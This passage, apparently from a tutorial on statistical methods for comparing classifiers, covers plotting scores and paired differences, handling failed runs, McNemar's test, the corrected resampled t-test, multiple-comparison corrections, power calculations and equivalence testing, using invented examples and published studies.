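A box can be narrow because the researcher changed very little between runs. In the earlier example of ten seeds on a single split, the network's scores had a standard deviation of 1.1 points. For normally distributed scores, a box is about 1.35 standard deviations long, so the network's box would be about 1.5 points long. The support vector machine's box would be a line. With new splits, the network's box would typically be twice as long.

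If every run used the same test examples, the ranking of two classifiers could reverse on another split even when their boxes don't overlap. The caption should therefore state whether the runs differ in their splits, their seeds or both.

The box also varies more by chance when there are fewer runs. With ten independent, normally distributed scores and a standard deviation of 2.2 points, a typical box is about 3 points long, but each edge moves by roughly a point from one set of ten to the next, so a box of 2 or 4 points would not be unusual. Krzywinski and Altman warn that samples of five to ten from the same population can give very different boxes, and they advise showing individual data points instead when there are fewer than five.

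Some software adds a notch to each box to mark an approximate 95% interval for the median. The notch extends 1.58 times the interquartile range divided by √*n* on either side of the median. For the network, that is 1.58 × 4.0/√10, or 2.0 points, so the notch runs from 88.75% to 92.75%, past the top of the box. The forest's notch also extends beyond its box, and Krzywinski and Altman recommend leaving notches out in such cases. The formula also requires independent scores, so the notches are too narrow when splits overlap.

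### Plotting every score and every difference

With ten runs, there is little reason to plot a summary instead of the individual scores. Krishnamachari suggests showing every point when there are 20 or fewer. For the invented example, a single panel would have one column of dots for the network and one for the forest, with a line joining the two scores from each split. Six lines would slope down from the network to the forest, two would be level and two would slope up.

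This plot would also help explain the forest's outlying point. The forest scored 83.5% on split 7, where the network also had its lowest score, 87.0%, so that test set was probably unusually hard for both classifiers. Separate boxes could not show that the two low scores came from the same split.

A second panel would show the ten differences as dots, with a line at zero and the mean of 1.5 points marked with its interval. The researcher could add a box, which would run from 0 to 3.0 points, with a median of 2.0 and whiskers from −2.0 to 4.0. The dots are more informative than the box because they show that two of the ten differences are exactly zero.

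Joining all the scores for five classifiers makes the plot crowded. A clearer plot shows the differences between one reference classifier, chosen before the experiment, and each of the other four.

Bar charts are a poor alternative. If the vertical axis starts at 88%, the network's bar is 2.5 points tall and the forest's is 1.0, so the network looks two and a half times as good. Krzywinski and Altman strongly discourage bars with error bars for this kind of data, partly because the relative heights depend on the baseline.

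### Two published figures

Two older studies illustrate how plotting scores differs from plotting the differences between scores. They are useful here as examples of plotting, not as evidence about today's classifiers.

*Data mining methods in the prediction of Dementia* (Maroco, Silva and colleagues, 2011) compared ten classifiers on 400 elderly patients with mild cognitive impairment, 125 of whom later developed dementia. Each classifier's boxplot summarizes just five test accuracies, one from each fold of 5-fold cross-validation. Plotting them as five dots would take no more space and would show every value.

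Each fold contained about 80 patients, so at 70% accuracy, test-set noise alone is about 5 percentage points. The support vector machine had the highest median accuracy, 76%, followed by the random forest at about 73%, a gap of roughly two patients per fold. The researchers analysed the scores as paired, but the boxes don't show which scores belong to the same fold.

The plot would also benefit from a line at 69%, the accuracy of predicting that nobody will develop dementia. Several classifiers had medians below it, including linear discriminant analysis at 66%, partly because the researchers set some methods to treat the two outcomes as equally common. This setting lowers accuracy but finds more of the rarer cases. Linear discriminant analysis typically found 64% of the patients who developed dementia, compared with only 30% for the support vector machine. Maroco and colleagues plotted this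 measure separately and preferred linear discriminant analysis and the random forest overall.

Koutsoukas, Monaghan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep-learning*, plotted differences in performance instead. They trained a deep neural network and five versions of classical methods to predict whether molecules act on particular proteins. Repeating each experiment three times on seven datasets gave 21 paired differences per method. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing.

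The network's scores ranged from 0.843 to 0.987, and those of the support vector machine with curved boundaries from 0.845 to 0.980. Separate boxes would have looked almost the same, because most of the spread came from some datasets being harder than others. Pairing the scores shows that the network had a small but fairly consistent lead: it was ahead in 19 of the 21 comparisons, by 0.009 on average.

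A plot of differences can still mislead if it doesn't show which dataset each point came from. The network's mean lead over *k*-nearest neighbours, which classifies a molecule by the known molecules most similar to it, was 0.092, but the median lead was only 0.055. On one dataset the lead was about 0.3 in all three repeats, which pulled up the mean. Colouring the points by dataset would show this, and also that the 21 differences come from only seven datasets.

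### Failed runs, the mean and the median

The choice between mean and median can also change which model scores higher on a single dataset. Eve and colleagues took BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, two language models already trained on large amounts of text, and trained them further to predict the star ratings of Yelp reviews. With 3,000 training reviews, XLM-RoBERTa was more accurate on most splits. But it occasionally failed to learn and scored very badly, so BERT's mean accuracy was 0.56 points higher.

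In 50 repeats of the comparison on different samples of reviews, BERT came out ahead 24% of the time with one split, 30% when accuracy was averaged over five splits and 56% when it was averaged over 20. With a single split and more test reviews, BERT led in at most 18% of comparisons, because the extra reviews only made the accuracy estimates for the same trained models more precise. BERT's lead in mean accuracy could also be due to chance, since a gap at least this large would occur about 4% of the time if the two models were equally good on average.

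A simpler invented case shows why averaging changes the winner. Suppose classifier A scores 60% in 95% of its runs and 20% in the rest, which count as failures, while classifier B always scores 59%. A's mean is 0.95 × 60 + 0.05 × 20, or 58%, so B is better on average although A scores higher in 95% of single runs. In 20 independent runs, A has a 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%, chance of at least one failure. A single failure lowers A's average to 58%, so B wins 64% of comparisons based on 20 runs. A's median is usually 60%, whether its failures score 20% or 50%.

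Which classifier is better depends on how someone will use it. If they will train it once and use the result, the mean is the right summary, because it reflects both how often runs fail and how badly. If they want to know what a typical run looks like, the median is more useful, but the researcher should report the number of failures next to it. If they would notice a failed run and train again, the researcher can make retraining part of the learning algorithm by applying a rule such as "retrain if validation accuracy is below 40%" on every split. The mean is then the right summary again, and the extra training counts towards the computing budget.

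Runs that crash without producing a score also need a rule. Krishnamachari advises deciding before the experiment what counts as a failed run, reporting how many runs were left out, and giving the result with and without them if leaving them out changes it much. An unfavourable score is not a valid reason to exclude a run.

For this reason, the forest's result on split 7 has to stay in the comparison. Removing only that score would raise the forest's mean from 89.0% to 89.6% and cut the network's lead from 1.5 points to 0.9. Removing the whole split for both classifiers would leave a lead of 1.3 points. The outlying point is a good reason to look for a fault, such as a damaged file or a training run that stopped early, but if there was no fault, the forest's mean remains 89.0%.

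## When is a small accuracy gap more than noise?

In the invented example, the network leads the forest by 1.5 points on average but loses on two of the ten splits. To run a significance test, the researcher assumes that the two classifiers are equally accurate and calculates how likely chance would be to produce a gap at least this large in either direction. This probability is the p-value, and by convention a value below 0.05 counts as significant. When two classifiers are equally accurate, a sound test should therefore report a significant difference only about 5% of the time. Some popular tests do so several times as often because they treat overlapping splits as independent.

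### Two trained models on one test set

The simplest case is comparing two trained models, like the ones the blood-cell company has to choose between. Suppose the network gets 181 of 200 test examples right and the forest gets 178.

| | Forest right | Forest wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Network right | 171 | 10 |
| Network wrong | 7 | 12 |

On 183 of the examples, the models were both right or both wrong, which doesn't help to rank them. McNemar's test uses only the other 17. If the models were equally accurate, each of these 17 examples would be as likely to favour the forest as the network, like a coin toss. The probability that 17 tosses divide 10 to 7 or more unevenly is

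$$
p = 2\sum_{k=10}^{17}\binom{17}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{17} \approx 0.63
$$

A lead of this size would be common even if the models were equally good. For larger counts, researchers often use an approximation described in *Block-regularized 5 × 2 Cross-validated McNemar's Test for Comparing Two Classification Algorithms* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023). They subtract 1 from the difference between the two counts, square the result and divide by the sum of the counts. Here that gives (3 − 1)²/17, or 0.24, far below the 3.84 needed for significance.

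If exactly one of the two models is right on 17 of the 200 test examples, the network would have to be right on at least 13 of those 17, a lead of 4.5 points, to get a p-value below 0.05. A lead of three examples out of 200 can never be significant, because even if the forest was never right where the network was wrong, the p-value would be 0.25.

McNemar's test assumes that the test examples are independent. If the test set included several photographs of each patient, the classifiers' disagreements would probably cluster by patient and the p-value would be too small.

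The test also does not account for how the results might change if the two classifiers were retrained on other data. Dietterich still recommended it for learning algorithms that take too much computation to run more than once, because it was the only one of five tests with an acceptable rate of false positives in that situation.

### Why the ordinary t-test misleads

With ten splits, many researchers use a paired t-test. They divide the mean of the paired differences by its simple standard error:

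$$
t = \frac{\bar d}{s/\sqrt{K}} = \frac{1.5}{2.0/\sqrt{10}} = 2.37
$$

Here *d̄* is the mean difference, *s* the standard deviation of the differences and *K* the number of splits. With ten differences, a *t* of 2.37 has a p-value of about 0.04, which a paper could call significant. The 95% confidence interval for the network's lead runs from 0.1 to 2.9 points.

The calculation assumes the ten differences are independent, but overlapping splits share any error that comes from the dataset itself. Adding splits shrinks the calculated standard error without reducing this shared error, so a researcher with enough computing time could make almost any gap look significant.

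### The corrected resampled t-test

Nadeau and Bengio corrected the standard error for this overlap. Let ρ be the correlation between the differences on two splits. Putting it into the earlier formula for the variance of an average, and allowing for the shared variation that the observed variance *s*² leaves out, gives

$$
\mathrm{Var}(\bar d) = s^2\left(\frac{1}{K} + \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\right)
$$

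As before, their approximation sets ρ equal to the test fraction. This would be exactly right if a score depended only on which examples were in the test set, and not on which particular examples the model had learned from. Two splits would then be correlated only through the test examples they share. With 80/20 splits, ρ is 0.2 and ρ/(1 − ρ) is 0.25, which is the size of the test set divided by the size of the training set. The corrected resampled t-test is therefore

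$$
t = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\left(\frac{1}{K} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right)s^2}} = \frac{1.5}{\sqrt{(0.1 + 0.25)\times 4.0}} = 1.27
$$

The p-value rises to about 0.24, and the interval now runs from −1.2 to 4.2 points. The data are compatible with the network being anywhere from about one point worse than the forest to about four points better.

More splits hardly change this result. The table assumes that the mean and standard deviation of the differences stay at 1.5 and 2.0 points.

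| Number of splits | Ordinary *t* | Ordinary p-value | Corrected *t* | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.68 | 0.17 | 1.12 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 2.37 | 0.04 | 1.27 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 3.35 | 0.003 | 1.37 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 7.50 | below 0.0001 | 1.47 | 0.14 |
| Unlimited | no limit | approaches 0 | 1.50 | 0.13 |

Even with unlimited splits, the corrected standard error is half the standard deviation of the differences, or 1.0 point. Significance requires a *t* of 1.96, so the average lead would have to be almost 2 points. Only more labelled examples would lower that threshold much, because changing the split ratio has little effect. With unlimited 90/10 splits, the correction is smaller but the test sets are noisier, so if test-set noise causes most of the variation, the standard error is still about 1.0 point.

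If the approximation is right, the ordinary test with 80/20 splits wrongly finds a difference between two equally accurate algorithms about 26% of the time with ten splits and about 70% of the time with 100.

### How often each test is wrong

In 1998, Dietterich measured the false-positive rates of five tests and concluded that researchers should never use two of them. One is the ordinary paired t-test on repeated random splits. The other compares two proportions as if each classifier had been scored on a separate test set.

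Yang and colleagues later ran a larger set of tests, including on some of Dietterich's problems. To measure false positives, they needed pairs of algorithms with equal true error rates. In one simulated task with six classes, they distorted the distance measure of a nearest-neighbour classifier until its error rate matched a decision tree's 12.27%, so any significant difference between the two was a false positive. The table gives each test's false positive rate, which should be 5%.

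| Test | Simulated errors | Six-class simulation | Two-class simulation | Printed letters | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary t-test, 15 random splits | 47.8 | 27.2 | 31.2 | 38.5 | 25.0 |
| Ordinary t-test, 10-fold cross-validation | 4.3 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 14.2 | 9.0 |
| Corrected t-test, 15 random splits | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 7.5 | 0.0 |
| 5×2 t-test | 3.4 | 5.0 | 8.4 | 6.1 | 8.0 |
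| McNemar's test, one split | 3.1 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 6.2 | 6.0 |

The ordinary test on random splits was wrong between a quarter and almost half of the time. The approximation predicts about 47% for its design, which held out a third of the data. This nearly matches the first column, where the researchers simulated the errors directly, without any training. In the other columns, where training affected the results, the rate was lower but still far too high. The corrected test stayed close to 5%, but it used 90/10 splits, so the correction is not the only difference between the two rows. The figures for handwritten digits are rough because they come from only 100 datasets.

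The test comparing two proportions had false-alarm rates of 1.4% to 5.6% here, which is better than Dietterich's warning suggests. When two models are scored on the same examples, McNemar's test is still the better choice because the two-proportion test ignores the pairing between their results.

### The 5×2 test

Dietterich's own proposal was the 5×2 cross-validation test. The researcher cuts the data in half at random, trains both algorithms on one half, tests them on the other, and then swaps the halves. Doing this five times gives ten differences. If *d*<sub>i1</sub> and *d*<sub>i2</sub> are the two differences from the *i*-th cut and *s*<sub>i</sub>² is the sum of their squared deviations from their mean, the test statistic is

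$$
t = \frac{d_{11}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}s_i^2}}
$$

The researcher compares the test statistic with a *t* distribution with five degrees of freedom. The two training sets in each split share no examples, which removes one source of correlation. Dietterich recommended the test for algorithms that are practical to run ten times, because it was slightly more powerful than McNemar's test and directly measured the variation due to the training set.

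The numerator contains only the first of the ten differences, so listing the same results in another order can change the test's conclusion. To fix this, Alpaydin (1998), in *Combined 5x2cv F-Test for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, proposed a version that combines all ten differences. In Alpaydin's simulations, this version had fewer false positives and more power. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, its false-positive rates were between 1.0% and 6.0%.

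Both versions train on only half the data, so they may favour a different algorithm than training on all the data would. On the invented learning curves, the forest leads the network by 1.2 points with 500 training examples, but the network leads by 1.5 points with 800. A researcher who plans to train on all the data could therefore get a valid 5×2 result in favour of the wrong algorithm.

Yang and colleagues proposed another variant that averages the ten McNemar tables from five such cuts, chosen so that the training sets overlap evenly. Because the tables are correlated, they count the ten as only about 1.8 independent tables. Their test had the lowest false-alarm rates, 0.5% to 2.5%, and the most power in their experiments. It too trains on half the data, and the main evidence for it so far comes from its designers.

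### No exact standard error from one dataset

The corrected test uses an approximation because one dataset doesn't contain enough information for an exact calculation. If the sample happens to favour the network by a point, all the differences shift by a point and their spread stays the same, so measuring the spread can't reveal the shift.

Eve and colleagues cite Nadeau and Bengio's proof that no estimate built from the individual test errors, their squares and their products gives the right variance on average for every possible problem. Bengio and Grandvalet gave the corresponding result for *k*-fold cross-validation in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* (2004). Every usable test therefore needs an assumption about how the scores are related.

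Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, made a different assumption, called stability. Roughly, replacing one training example must have very little effect on the model's errors, and the effect must shrink fast enough as the dataset grows. Under this condition, they proved that in large samples one can treat the *n* individual results of a *k*-fold cross-validation almost as if they were independent. Each example counts as +1 if only the network was right, −1 if only the forest was right and 0 otherwise. If *σ̂* is the standard deviation of these *n* values, the 95% interval for the lead is

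$$
\bar d \pm 1.96\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}
$$

Suppose that in a 5-fold cross-validation of the 1,000 invented examples, only the network was right on 50 and only the forest on 35. The network's lead is again 1.5 points. The standard deviation is √(0.085 − 0.015²), or 0.29, so the interval is 1.5 ± 1.8 points, from −0.3 to 3.3. It is much narrower than the corrected t-test's interval, but it still includes zero.

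The narrower interval also applies only to the average accuracy of the models trained in this cross-validation, with their random seeds fixed. The corrected t-test compares the learning algorithms, so it has to allow for other training sets that might have been drawn.

Bayle and colleagues tested their method on particle-physics and flight-delay data, using between 700 and 11,000 examples. With strongly regularized networks and shallow forests, the method's false-positive rate stayed below 5%, and it detected more true differences than the alternatives. When they made both algorithms less stable by weakening the network's regularization and growing deeper trees, every test except the one based on a single split exceeded 5%. Yang and colleagues, who counted false positives about the learning algorithms, found rates of 4.6% to 10.6% for the same method. It therefore seems best suited to large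 samples and stable algorithms, and may not suit a flexible network trained on 800 examples.

### A valid test can still miss real differences

The corrected t-test avoids most false alarms, but it also misses many true differences. Eve and colleagues measured this with three image networks trained to recognise cancer in tissue images. They compared each pair at five dataset sizes from 30 to 800 images, making 15 comparisons. To find out which network was really better, they repeated each experiment on 50 samples and scored the models on a very large separate set of images. By this standard, 14 of the 15 differences were significant.

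They then checked how often a researcher with one sample and 20 splits would have detected these 14 differences with the corrected test. The test never detected nine of them. The two highest detection rates were 32% and 26%, both with 800 images. Using more than five or ten splits helped little or not at all, as expected from the limit on *t*.

The averages were more reliable. At the two largest sizes, one network was worse than the other two, and it ranked last by its average over 20 splits in all 50 repeats. A researcher can therefore have the right ranking without being able to show that it is significant. These results cover three networks on one kind of image, and the power would be higher for larger gaps.

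Eve and colleagues also checked the test for false alarms by comparing each network with itself on different splits. The test found a difference in at most 8% of cases with two splits, at most 6% with three to ten, and less than 3% on average. This check is easier to pass than a real comparison because both sets of scores come from the same algorithm and dataset. Any effect of the dataset therefore cancels out, and so does the correlation that the correction is meant to handle. Yang and colleagues compared different algorithms with equal accuracy, so their results are better evidence that the corrected test works.

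### Which test to use

McNemar's test is the natural choice for comparing two trained models on one test set. For comparing learning algorithms over repeated random splits, the corrected resampled t-test is currently the most defensible standard method. It rests on a rough approximation, but it has held up in experiments and takes one line of code. Its confidence interval is more useful than its p-value because it shows how large the difference could plausibly be. Showing that two classifiers are equally good requires a separate equivalence test, because a non-significant result doesn't establish this.

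The researcher must fix the number of splits before looking at the results, because stopping as soon as a result becomes significant would produce many false positives with either the ordinary or the corrected test. In the invented example, the first three differences of 3, 2 and 3 points give a p-value of 0.015 with the ordinary test and 0.03 even with the corrected one. The fourth difference, −2 points, raises these to about 0.3 and 0.4.

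Two researchers could also reach different verdicts from the same dataset because they split it differently. Bouckaert and Frank (2004) studied replicability, which is how often two independent runs of a test agree. According to Eve and colleagues, they found that replicability depends on the number of repetitions behind each performance estimate. Averaging over ten or more splits is worthwhile because the result depends less on any single split, even though the extra splits add little statistical power.

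### The probability of outperforming

Bouthillier and colleagues proposed estimating the probability that one algorithm beats the other in a single paired run, rather than testing the average gap. The estimate is the share of runs the algorithm wins. They compute a confidence interval by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing the same number of pairs at random with replacement and recalculating the share each time. They conclude that algorithm A is better only if the lower end of the interval is above 0.5 and the upper end is above 0.75. The first condition is meant to rule out chance, and the second rules out differences too small to matter.

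"Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks" suggests a threshold of 0.75 for the probability that one model outperforms the other in a paired run. The threshold is a convention, but in the paper's five tasks it separated random fluctuations from typical published improvements. By the paper's calculation, 29 paired runs are enough to detect a probability of 0.75 while keeping both false positives and misses at 5%.

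They compared this rule with common practice by simulating pairs of algorithms, using the variances they had measured in those tasks.

| Rule | Finds a difference when there is none | Misses a meaningful difference |
|---|---|---|
| Compare one run of each | about 10% | about 75% |
| Compare averages of 50 runs, with a fixed threshold | under 5% | about 90% |
| Probability of outperforming, 50 runs | about 5% | about 30% |

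Comparing averages did badly in the simulation because a gap had to be about two standard deviations of a single run to count, a threshold chosen to match typical published improvements. Bouthillier and colleagues point out that a t-test adjusts this threshold to the variance and the number of runs. The simulation didn't include a t-test, so it doesn't show that their rule is better than a corrected t-test.

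Suppose the network had won on 8 of 10 splits. Its estimated probability of winning would be 0.8, above the threshold, but the bootstrap interval would run from 0.5 to 1.0. Because the lower end isn't above 0.5, the result would be inconclusive under the rule. In the invented experiment, the network won on 6 splits and tied on 2. If ties don't count as wins, the estimate is 0.6 and the interval runs from 0.3 to 0.9.

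These intervals are still too narrow, because the bootstrap treats the ten splits as independent. Suppose the network and the forest were equally accurate on average across all possible datasets of 1,000 examples, and the differences between them varied as much as in the invented example. By Nadeau and Bengio's approximation, the effect shared by all splits of one dataset would have a standard deviation of 1.0 point. In about one dataset in eleven, that effect would be large enough for the network to beat the forest on more than 75% of an unlimited number of splits. The simulation's 5% false-positive rate doesn't account for this effect, because the simulated scores didn't share a dataset.

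The share of wins also depends on how noisy the test is. If the network's average lead is 0.2 points and the paired differences have a standard deviation of 2.0 points, it would win about 54% of runs. If much larger test sets reduced the standard deviation to 0.2 points, it would win about 84% with the same lead. A high share of wins therefore doesn't mean that the difference is large enough to matter in practice. But the share is easy to understand and a useful addition to the mean difference and its corrected interval.

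### How many published claims could be chance?

Most published comparisons don't include a significance test. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) examined papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference on medical image analysis. More than 80% of the 126 classification papers claimed their new method was the best, but only 13% backed their conclusions with a significance test. The median gap between the top two methods was 1 percentage point of accuracy, and the median test set had 500 images.

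For 43 classification papers that reported enough detail, the researchers estimated the probability of a false claim, meaning the probability that the second-ranked method was really as good as the winner or better. It was above 5% in 86% of the papers and above 30% in 58% of them. The published numbers in those 86% didn't rule out chance by the usual standard, though the claims may still be true.

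Their calculation is a Bayesian method related to McNemar's test. It starts by treating all combinations of true accuracies as equally plausible, then updates this with the number of images that only one of the two methods classified correctly. With the invented counts of 10 for the network and 7 for the forest, the probability that the forest is at least as accurate as the network is 24%. A p-value is instead the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the classifiers were equally good.

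The papers rarely gave these counts, so the researchers estimated them. They trained five kinds of network on 12 other medical imaging tasks and found that two networks were typically both right on 67% of the images. They used this figure for every paper except where it was impossible, which is often the case when accuracy is high. For example, if one method is right 90.5% of the time and the other 89%, both must be right on at least 79.5% of the images. In such cases the researchers used the minimum, which implies that the two methods never fail on the same image. Real classifiers share many of their errors, so using the minimum overstates how often they disagree. In the invented example, it raises the probability of a false claim from 24% to 32%.

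Christodoulou and colleagues repeated the analysis with 47% and 83% in place of 67% and reached the same overall conclusion. They calculated that a test set would need to be at least eight times the median size, or about 4,000 images, to bring the probability below 5% for a 1-point gap.

The model also ignores the possibility that training the two models with another seed would have reversed their order. Including this possibility would make the claims weaker. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, November 2025) adds this variation by assuming that each method's accuracy has a standard deviation of 1 point across seeds. In its simulations, a gap of 1 point remained doubtful however large the test set was, and a convincing claim needed a gap of more than 3 points.

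One can check this result by hand. With an unlimited test set, if each method's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1 point between runs, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 points. A gap of 1 point would leave a 24% chance that the lower-scoring method was at least as good on average.

The assumed 1 point is uncertain. It comes from studies in which the standard deviation ranged from 0.2 to 2.4 points, and the classification studies among them measured AUC instead of accuracy. Their test sets were also small, with fewer than 200 cases. Jordan found that much of the variation between seeds on a small test set can be test-set noise. The original model already includes that noise, so the simulation may count some of it twice. Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates could be too high for large test sets. Averaging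 each method over several seeds would reduce the problem.

### Comparing five classifiers at once

Comparing every pair of five classifiers takes ten tests. If all five classifiers were equally accurate and each test had a 5% chance of a false positive, ten independent tests would have a 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%, chance of producing at least one. These tests aren't independent, since each classifier appears in four of them, but the risk is still well above 5%.

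The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons. With ten pairs, a difference is significant only if its p-value is below 0.005. If the researcher decides in advance to compare only the network with each of the other four classifiers, the limit is 0.0125. Holm's method is slightly less strict but still keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. For four comparisons, it checks the smallest p-value against 0.05/4, the next against 0.05/3, then 0.05/2 and 0.05. Once a p-value is above its limit, that difference and all the remaining ones are treated as not significant.

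If each of the four sets of paired differences in the invented example has a standard deviation of 2.0 points, the corrected t-test gives these results.

| Network compared with | Mean lead | Corrected *t* | p-value | Holm's limit | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 7.5 points | 6.34 | 0.0001 | 0.0125 | yes |
| Softmax regression | 4.5 points | 3.80 | 0.004 | 0.017 | yes |
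| Support vector machine | 2.0 points | 1.69 | 0.13 | 0.025 | no |
| Random forest | 1.5 points | 1.27 | 0.24 | not tested | no |

The network is more accurate than the decision tree and softmax regression, but the experiment doesn't show a clear difference between the network and either the support vector machine or the forest. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend highlighting every method that is statistically close to the best. In this table, those are the network, the support vector machine and the forest.

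Five classifiers form ten pairs, and a researcher who looks at the ranking first and then tests only the most interesting pair has still made ten comparisons. The correction for multiple comparisons has to cover all ten. Even if the classifiers were equally good, the measured accuracies of the best and worst would differ by more than those of a typical pair, because the researcher picked them for being furthest apart.

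In a competition with hundreds of entries, the correction for multiple comparisons becomes so strict that hardly any gap between the leaders is statistically significant. Bouthillier and colleagues accept that the choice of winner is then partly arbitrary, since another test set might have changed the order. A study that compares classifiers on many datasets needs different tests, because each dataset then counts as one independent observation.

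## How large must the experiment be, and when are two classifiers equally good?

The corrected t-test found no significant difference between the network and the forest. Either the two are about equally accurate, or the experiment was too small to detect the gap between them. A researcher can guard against the second possibility by calculating the experiment's power beforehand. Power is the probability of a significant result if a true gap of a given size exists. Many researchers treat 80% power as the minimum, according to *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020).

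### Test examples for two trained models

When two trained models share a test set, power depends on the number of test examples, the true accuracy gap and the disagreement rate, which is the share of examples on which exactly one model is right. In the invented example, the disagreement rate was 8.5% (17 of 200 examples).

Each test example scores +1 if only the network is right, −1 if only the forest is right, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the accuracy gap *g*, and the average squared score is the disagreement rate *ψ*. The variance of the scores is therefore *ψ* − *g*², which is almost exactly *ψ* when the gap is small. With *m* test examples, the standard error of the measured gap is about √(*ψ*/*m*).

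A measured gap is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly that large, chance would push the measured gap below the threshold half the time. For 80% power, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting *g* equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for *m* gives

$$
m \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\psi}{g^2} = \frac{7.85\,\psi}{g^2}
$$

If two classifiers disagree on 8.5% of examples, detecting a true gap of 1.5 points with 80% power requires 7.85 × 0.085/0.015², or about 3,000 test examples. With only 200, the power is about 11%, and the true gap would have to be about 5.8 points for the power to reach 80%.

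| True gap | Test examples at 5% disagreement | At 8.5% | At 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 15,700 | 26,700 | 47,100 |
| 1 point | 3,900 | 6,700 | 11,800 |
| 1.5 points | 1,700 | 3,000 | 5,200 |
| 3 points | 400 | 700 | 1,300 |

Two models that rarely disagree are easier to rank. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) applies the same formula to methods for answering questions about long videos. With 200 questions, a 3.0-point gain from supplying extra evidence was more informative than a 3.5-point gain from selecting different video frames, because the extra evidence changed the outcome on only 2.5% to 7.5% of the questions.

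The disagreement rate is usually unknown before the experiment, but *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives limits for it in the setting of medical tests. The rate cannot be smaller than the accuracy gap, and if the two models' errors are independent it equals *p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> − 2*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>, where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are their accuracies. For accuracies of 90.5% and 89.0%, these limits are 1.5% and 18.4%, so the test set would need between about 500 and 6,400 examples. Measuring disagreement on validation data narrows this range.

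*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the exact and continuity-corrected forms of McNemar's test have less power than the uncorrected form, so they need somewhat more examples. With 3,000 examples, the continuity correction lowers the power only from 80% to about 78%.

### Why runs cannot replace test examples

Comparing learning algorithms also requires enough runs. If the paired differences from *K* independent runs have a standard deviation of *s*, the same reasoning gives

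$$
K \approx \frac{7.85\,s^2}{g^2}
$$

With a standard deviation of 2.0 points and a true gap of 1.5 points, this comes to 14 runs, or about 16 after allowing for the uncertainty in *s*. But each independent run would need newly collected data, and the ten invented splits all reuse the same 1,000 examples. With the corrected t-test, even unlimited splits of those examples would give only a 32% chance of detecting a 1.5-point gap. To reach 80%, the researcher would need about 6,200 labelled examples with ten splits, or about 3,500 with unlimited splits, assuming the gap stays the same and the noise shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the dataset's size.

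More runs average out luck in training, and a larger test set reduces the effect of which cases it happens to contain. Suppose the true gap between a trained network and a trained forest varies from one training to the next with a standard deviation of 1.0 point, and the choice of 200 test cases shifts the measured gap with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If every run uses the same test set, the measured gap has these standard errors.

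| Runs of each classifier | Test examples | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1.80 points |
| 10 | 200 | 1.53 points |
| 1,000 | 200 | 1.50 points |
| 1 | 20,000 | 1.01 points |
| 10 | 20,000 | 0.35 points |

A thousand runs on the small test set give a less precise estimate than a single run on the large one. But the single run is still uncertain by one point, and no test set can reduce this uncertainty.

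### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal

With 200 test examples, an experiment would miss a true gap of 1.5 points about 89% of the time. A non-significant result is therefore almost as likely when the gap exists as when it doesn't, so it is weak evidence about whether the gap exists.

A large p-value doesn't show that two classifiers are equally good either. In *Time for a Change* (2016), Benavoli, Corani and colleagues compared two related probabilistic classifiers on 54 datasets. On one dataset the p-value was 0.62, and almost all the differences between the classifiers were smaller than one point. On another the p-value was 0.60, but the differences were far more spread out, so a sizeable gap remained possible. Conversely, the difference on a hepatitis dataset was significant (p = 0.048) but too small to matter.

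### Two one-sided tests

To show that two classifiers are practically equal, the researcher must first choose an equivalence margin, the largest gap that would make no practical difference. Where a standard significance test assumes that there is no gap, an equivalence test assumes that the gap is at least as large as the margin. The researcher can claim equivalence only if the data provide enough evidence to reject that assumption.

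The standard method uses two one-sided tests. For the invented example and a margin of 2 points, one tests whether the data rule out a network lead of 2 points or more, and the other whether they rule out a forest lead of 2 points or more. The mean difference is 1.5 points and its corrected standard error is 1.18, so the two statistics are

$$
\frac{1.5-2}{1.18} = -0.42 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1.5+2}{1.18} = 2.96
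$$

The data rule out a forest lead of 2 points (*p* = 0.008) but not a network lead of 2 points (*p* = 0.34). Both p-values must be below 0.05, so the experiment doesn't show equivalence.

A confidence interval gives the same answer. The classifiers count as equivalent at the 5% level if the whole 90% interval for the gap lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test leaves 5% in one tail. The risk of wrongly declaring equivalence is still at most 5%, since the true gap can't lie beyond both ends of the margin at once. Krishnamachari recommends a 95% interval, which is stricter.

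For the invented example, the 90% interval runs from −0.7 to 3.7 points. The experiment shows neither that the network is better nor that the two are equal within any margin below 3.7 points. More splits would not help much, because even with unlimited splits the interval would extend 1.6 points on either side of the mean. With 1,000 examples, the experiment could therefore never show equivalence within one point. Showing this with 80% power would take about 8,600 examples, even if the two algorithms were exactly equal and the number of splits unlimited. For two trained models that disagree on 8.5% of examples, a test set of about 7,300 would be enough.

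### How many runs does equivalence need?

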